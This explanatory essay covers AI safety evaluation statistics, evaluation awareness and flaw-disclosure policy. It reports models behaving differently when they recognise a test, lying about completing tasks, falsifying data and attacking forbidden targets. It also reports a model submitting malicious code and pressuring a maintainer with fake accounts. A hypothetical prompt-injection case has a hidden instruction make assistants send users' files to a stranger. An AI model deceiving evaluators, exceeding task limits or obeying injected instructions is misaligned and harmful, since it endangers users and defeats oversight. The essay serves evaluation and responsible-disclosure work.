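A clean result can't prove that a model will never give a dangerous answer. A model that gives one once in a million prompts has a 99.95 per cent chance of answering 520 prompts without doing so, and a model that can never give one has a 100 per cent chance, so the result barely distinguishes the two. Testing more prompts would make a one-in-a-million failure easier to detect, but the failure could always be rarer, or need an attack that nobody has tried.

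A reproduced success applies to only one version of the model and its safeguards, and the developer may fix the weakness. It is also weak evidence of how often the failure occurs. In the earlier table, a single failure adds at most one bit of evidence for elevated risk, even though reproducing that failure proves the behaviour is possible.

### Independent trials and a fixed judge

All these figures assume independent trials. But people often write many prompts as variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will tend to refuse the rest. If AdvBench consisted of groups of 25 related prompts with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, its 520 prompts would be equivalent to roughly 153 independent ones. The 3.8 bits at a failure rate of 1 in 100 would shrink to about 1.1.

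For the same reason, an expert's 100 prompts, each adapted to the last reply, count as a single trial in the formula.

Published results often leave out the information needed for these corrections. In its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 were bad. Readers could estimate the share of prompts that caused trouble but not the share of responses that were bad, which is closer to what users would experience.

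The formulas also assume that the judge applies the same rule throughout, because the rule determines what counts as a failure. If the judge misses a quarter of the harmful answers, the clean result worth 3.8 bits is worth about 2.8. A more sensitive judge can therefore improve a test more than extra prompts can. It might count partial steps towards a dangerous answer, which are more common than complete answers. But that changes the claim being tested, and a model that takes many partial steps may never give a complete dangerous answer.

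A clean result applies only to prompts like those in the test. The paper compared the prompts in AdvBench and another test suite to about 9,000 real user queries, and found that the suites' prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Real attackers' prompts may be closer to the suites, but the paper had no large public collection of them to compare.

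### Models that recognise a test

The most doubtful assumption is that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. In one condition of one Apollo test, GPT-5.5 showed signs of recognising an alignment test in 52 per cent of samples. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some of the model's reasoning explicitly named the test as one for sandbagging or deception. Across all of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 showed signs of recognising a test in 22.1 per cent of samples, up from 17.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 11.7 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex.

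Suppose, as a worst case, that a model with elevated risk fails on 1 per cent of prompts in ordinary use, but recognises 52 per cent of test prompts and never fails on those. It would fail on 0.48 per cent of the test prompts, slightly less than an acceptable model that fails on 0.5 per cent everywhere. A clean result would then be very weak evidence of *elevated* risk. If the model recognised the test once and never failed after that, adding more prompts wouldn't help either.

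Nobody has shown that GPT-5.5 does this, and recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave. In another of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. But *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) provides some evidence that awareness changes behaviour. It reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert misbehaviour and that adding awareness reduced it.

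The problem has grown since then. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Scheming research* page. Ivanov writes that Apollo gave the model's strong awareness of being tested as a reason. In May, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of awareness of being tested that Apollo had seen.

A falling rate of spoken awareness wouldn't necessarily be good news. Forkast quotes Apollo's warning about GPT-5.6 Sol that a lower rate could mean the awareness "is less visible to evaluators". METR said that if future models misbehaved much less in tests, it might become more worried about catastrophic misalignment, because the models might have learned to evade detection. This concern is consistent with the formula. If a well-behaved model and a model that hides its misbehaviour are equally likely to produce a clean result, the likelihood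 ratio is 1 and a clean result doesn't help us tell them apart.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, comes close to that situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found spoken awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo had three days for the work. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

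The number of runs also matters when rates are this low. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification.

Astra's other results show the risk of reading too much into a zero. OpenAI planted forbidden targets near some very difficult hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those targets in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned that this didn't show Astra would respect every limit. The UK institute then gave Astra simulated hacking tasks in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more clearly.

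More realistic tests can reduce the problem. When OpenAI replayed its employees' real coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6 per cent of them. Astra also received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57 per cent fewer when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model showed awareness. This is fairly good evidence that awareness doesn't explain the whole improvement. But OpenAI could exclude only the cases in which a model put its awareness into words, and it found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

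A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines a clean result more than it excuses a failure. In UK AISI's own hacking exercises, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

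One possible defence is that the model thought the people were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated this by recreating the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets weren't real, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such failures as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

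Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of being tested. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic has since published results from tools that read a model's internal activity. These linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or nothing on whether those choices made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic could find out by suppressing the awareness and rerunning the same tests, and the resulting failure rate would be a much better number to put into the formula.

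## How findings are reported and who receives them

Finding a failure helps only if the finding reaches someone who can act on it. Some reports describe a single flaw so that a developer can fix it. Others describe a whole evaluation so that readers can judge what a model can do or how well its safeguards work.

### One flaw in three companies' models

In a hypothetical case, an independent researcher named Mira finds that an instruction hidden in a document can make an AI assistant send its user's private files to a stranger. The attack works on assistants from three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and she wants all three to fix the problem before a criminal discovers it.

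Mira first has to find out where to send her report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. When policies addressed particular AI risks, they accepted reports of injected instructions like hers 71 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for jailbreaks and 17 per cent for hallucinations, in which a model makes things up.

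Piao and colleagues also looked at 320 public incidents involving AI companies. Most were about harmful content, whereas companies and academics mainly dealt with technical vulnerabilities. So companies often refuse reports about the kind of failure that most often makes the news.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw shared by three companies' AI assistants. One company runs a bounty, another has a general safety inbox, and the third has no reporting channel. If the researcher reports the flaw only to the first company, that company can fix its own assistant, but the other two may never hear about the problem. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a vulnerability in several AI services to report it separately to each organisation, which at least makes clear that the finder is responsible for telling them all.

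Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They identified five problems:

1. **Finding the right channel.** Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports, and even fewer knew about the bodies that coordinate repairs to ordinary software. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously.
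2. **Knowing what counts.** Google, for example, sorts attacks on prompts into four categories and accepts only three of them in its vulnerability programme. Organisations also classify harms differently, so one can't easily use another's records.
3. **Collecting the right details.** The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Developers want to know the model, the version, how the person reached it and from which country, but most forms collect only the model's name or leave a blank box for the rest. Longer forms help the recipient but discourage reporters.
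4. **Telling everyone affected.** Eight of the systems coordinate with other organisations, but there was little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Only two forms ask whether the flaw is already public, which recipients need to know to judge its urgency.
5. **Handling illegal evidence.** Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even for somebody who is trying to report it. Few of the systems offered any guidance on this.

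### One form, many recipients

FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, uses one form for every kind of flaw. Reporters first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Mira answers no, yes and no, so she then sees questions about malicious use. If she had answered yes to the last question, FLARE-AI would have directed her to the appropriate authorities instead of taking a report.

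Mira must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. She names the three assistants in her answers. FLARE-AI turns these answers into a file that other organisations' computers can read, and suggests recipients, such as the three developers, a coordinating body and a database of AI flaws. Mira chooses who receives the report, or downloads the file and sends it herself. The software doesn't store reports by default, which avoids creating a central collection of unrepaired flaws that attackers could steal.

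One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated software repairs since 1988. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC experts review each report from FLARE-AI and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build products on their models. They can also give the flaw a public identification number so that everyone knows they are discussing the same flaw.

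In Mira's case, CERT/CC might confirm the flaw, tell all three developers on the same day and agree on a publication date with them. Alder and Birch each add a filter within a week, while Cedar takes a month. Mira finds that a slightly different instruction gets past Birch's filter, so Birch has to try again. CERT/CC then publishes a notice, and Mira can describe the finding under her own name.

FLARE-AI doesn't fully work like this yet. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it on 1 July as a live demonstration (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). It delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a file and a list of suggested recipients. Carnegie Mellon lists CERT/CC's platform among those connected to FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the system increases reporting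 or speeds up repairs. For now, Mira would be wise to contact the developers directly as well.

FLARE-AI is software, so people still have to judge the reports and press slow companies to fix the flaws. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had proposed a dedicated Disclosure Coordination Center to route reports to everyone affected. CERT/CC could do some of that work if it has enough staff who understand AI and developers cooperate.

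### What a report on an evaluation should state

A report on a whole evaluation needs enough detail for readers to know what the score means. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook lists six things that such a report should state, subject to security and confidentiality. The table shows what leaving out each one could hide in an invented report that says only, "The model solved 30 of 100 hacking tasks."

| What the report should state | The facts in this case | What a reader might wrongly conclude without them |
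|---|---|---|
| The claim | The test was for the model's best performance, not for comparison | A rival that scored 40 in a different setup is better at hacking |
| The tasks | All 100 involved websites | The model would do about as well against industrial equipment |
| The exact system | The model had no web search | The public product, which has web search, would score the same |
| The budget | One attempt per task, at $10 each | The model can't solve the other 70 |
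| The elicitation | A standard harness and two days of adjustments | A skilled attacker would get no more out of the model |
| Checks for distorted results | 20 refusals, 5 tasks with missing files, and 6 successes by cheating | The model can solve 30 per cent of such tasks |

The last row changes the score itself. Without the cheating, the model solved 24 of the 95 solvable tasks, or 25 per cent. If it could have solved every task it refused, the figure would be 44 of 95, or 46 per cent. The published 30 per cent lies between the two, but a reader cannot tell how wide the range is.

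OpenAI recommends matching the harness to the claim. To find a model's best performance, an evaluator should use the strongest setup that a capable user might reasonably build. To compare two models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. To test safeguards, the evaluator should use the strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question. Testing only simple prompts supports only a claim about simple prompts, and an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger.

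A report on the budget should also include the average cost per success where possible. If a model solves a difficult task in 5 per cent of attempts, and each attempt costs $10, a success costs $200 on average. A reader who saw only the 5 per cent success rate might dismiss the danger, even though many criminals could afford $200.

The checks should cover *contamination*, meaning that the model saw the tasks or answers in training or could look them up during the test. OpenAI advises evaluators to use private or new tasks where they can, and to check first whether the model already knows details of a task. Evaluators should also announce changes to their methods. When METR expanded its task set and moved to different testing software, it reported the change and retested models under the new setup. Otherwise, readers might have mistaken a change in the test for a change in the models.

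OpenAI's list is good, but the company sells the models that outsiders would be testing, and the list omits some disclosures that bear on an evaluator's independence. Evaluators don't have to state who paid for the work, what access the company refused, or whether the company removed anything from the report. The exception for confidentiality could also cover a lot. An evaluator can at least tell readers that a company removed evidence, as METR did in its October assessment of Anthropic.

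### Secrecy and publication

People disagree most about when the public should learn of a flaw. Secrecy gives the developer time to fix it and keeps a working attack away from criminals. Publication warns users, regulators and other developers whose models may share the flaw, and embarrasses a company that has been slow to fix it. Which is better depends largely on who could use the information and whether the flaw is likely to be fixed.

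In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that current non-disclosure agreements go well beyond what safety requires. Anthropic forbids participants in its model safety bounty to reveal jailbreaks, and also the test questions, details of the filters or who else took part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the terms of this bounty and of OpenAI's biology bounty don't make clear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies.

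Someone who reports a flaw outside a bounty may never hear back from a person. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. Companies may fail to reply because they are short of staff or fear liability.

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem slightly when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has no safe way to report such a jailbreak to a developer. But the form only gives researchers a way to reach Anthropic, and doesn't settle when they may tell anyone else.

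The non-profit evaluator Transluce divides findings into two groups in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026. A *security vulnerability* is a reproducible weakness that malicious people could soon use to do concrete harm, and for which a specific technical fix is feasible. This group includes the most severe jailbreaks. A *behavioural flaw* is a problem such as flattery, manipulation, deception or hate speech. Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first, then publishes within 60 days unless both sides agree to wait longer because the developer is making a real effort to fix it. It decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice of a behavioural flaw.

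This distinction makes sense. Publishing that a chatbot encourages suicidal users helps people avoid it and tells criminals almost nothing useful. Mira's finding is riskier to publish, because anyone who learned the hidden instruction could start stealing files that day.

| Terms | Telling other affected developers | Telling the public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Not clearly allowed | The agreement covers all findings |
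| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Not without Anthropic's consent | Not without Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme for Claude Fable 5 | Allowed | Allowed, once the finder and Anthropic have coordinated the timing |
| Transluce, for security vulnerabilities | Allowed if the flaw may affect them | Generally within 60 days of telling the developer |
| Transluce, for behavioural flaws | Decided case by case | Decided case by case, sometimes without advance notice |

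Transluce's disclosure policy has several exceptions. Transluce may permanently withhold details that would mainly help attackers. It may also keep back some examples of an attack so that it can later check whether the developer fixed the general problem or only the examples it was shown. It may give no notice to developers that offer researchers no legal protection or have a pattern of retaliating against them. Most importantly, if a company grants Transluce special access under a binding secrecy agreement, that agreement takes priority over the policy. Evaluators with special access may therefore be less free to publish than those without it.

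Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which a non-disclosure agreement would keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also share their findings with governments and other affected developers. Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme comes fairly close to this, since anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, although it pays nothing. A similar rule could probably work for biology, as long as the prompts and answers stayed secret.

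### When a finding reaches the government

A report can also reach someone with the power to act before people agree on how serious the flaw is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of one such case. Amazon researchers got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June, three days after the model's release. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationalities, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

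Anthropic later tested less capable models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the original finding showed a gap in the safeguards but gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and an agreed measure of severity would have helped outsiders judge it.

Anthropic has since published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, from level 0 to level 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily attackers could turn it into a real attack, and how easily they could find the jailbreak. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak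 would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Under the draft, a reviewer may raise a level above the calculated score but can't lower it, which makes it harder for a company to play down a result. But if the company also assigns the scores, it can still understate them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to grade jailbreaks and publish how common and severe they are, and how long each company takes to fix them.

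### Legal protection for testers

Researchers who look for flaws by trying to produce harmful answers often violate a company's terms of use. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the implicit threat of a ban discourages safety research.

Two American laws create more serious risks. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring charges under the first law for good-faith security research. But in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, HackerOne's Ilona Cohen says this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A tester who searches a model for racial bias, for instance,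 may not be doing security research.

The second law has a similar gap. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the US Copyright Office refused an exemption for research on whether AI systems are trustworthy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research whose purpose isn't security. The Office considers exemptions every three years, and its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* shows that the current round is under way, with new proposals grouped into ten classes and renewed exemptions due to run from October 2027.

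A company can reduce some of these risks by offering a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take action against people who test its systems in good faith. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection at the time. In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers. They also agree to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support researchers if somebody else brings a claim over authorised work.

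The promise covers only the systems of the company that adopts it. If Alder adopted it but Birch and Cedar didn't, Mira would have protection for only a third of her tests. A company's promise also can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, though it would probably help Mira show that she had permission.

Some companies' own safe harbours leave gaps too. In the May 2026 rules for its software bug bounty, Anthropic promised not to pursue researchers who, in its sole judgement, act in good faith and follow the rules. But the programme excludes jailbreaks, which people are told to report to a separate email address, so someone who tests the model itself may be unsure whether the promise applies.

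A company's permission isn't enough if possessing the evidence is illegal. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet describes ministers' power to let selected organisations possess image generators adapted to produce child sexual abuse material, for purposes such as testing what the generators can do. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible authorised testers. An independent researcher without authorisation would gain no protection from this power and should not run such tests.

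### Flaws that nobody can simply patch

Jailbreaks are harder to fix than ordinary software bugs, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to them. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but the filter also flags harmless requests more often from people writing and debugging software.

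Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks, because repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. These views are compatible, because a filter may stop a known class of attack within days, while making a model resist attacks nobody has thought of could take many years.

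Other flaws are even harder to remove. Developers can't fix a model's tendency to flatter people or make up facts by editing a few lines of code, and retraining may reduce it without eliminating it. Some dangerous abilities are also the reason people buy the product, since a model that finds vulnerabilities for defenders can find them for attackers too. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't fix the copies people have downloaded.

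A 60-day deadline suits a flaw that the developer can fix in that time, because most users will be safe when the details come out. If no fix exists, publishing a working attack on day 60 may do as much harm as publishing it on day 1. But if the finder has to wait for a complete fix, the developer may be able to keep the flaw secret forever.

The best approach is probably to set different deadlines for disclosing different facts about a flaw. The public could learn on a fixed date that the flaw exists, which models have it, how serious it is and what each company has done about it. The working attack could stay secret for longer, or permanently if it would help someone build a weapon. For a downloadable model, the finder could also warn the companies that host it or build products on it, since they can add their own filters.

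A developer should act even when a flaw has no quick fix. Under Anthropic's draft scale, the lack of one is a reason to rate a jailbreak as more severe. Even if Cedar can't reliably train its assistant to ignore hidden instructions, it can make the assistant ask for the user's approval before sending a file. A 60-day deadline for that kind of protection would be reasonable, and CERT/CC could then publish its notice while Cedar kept working on the model.
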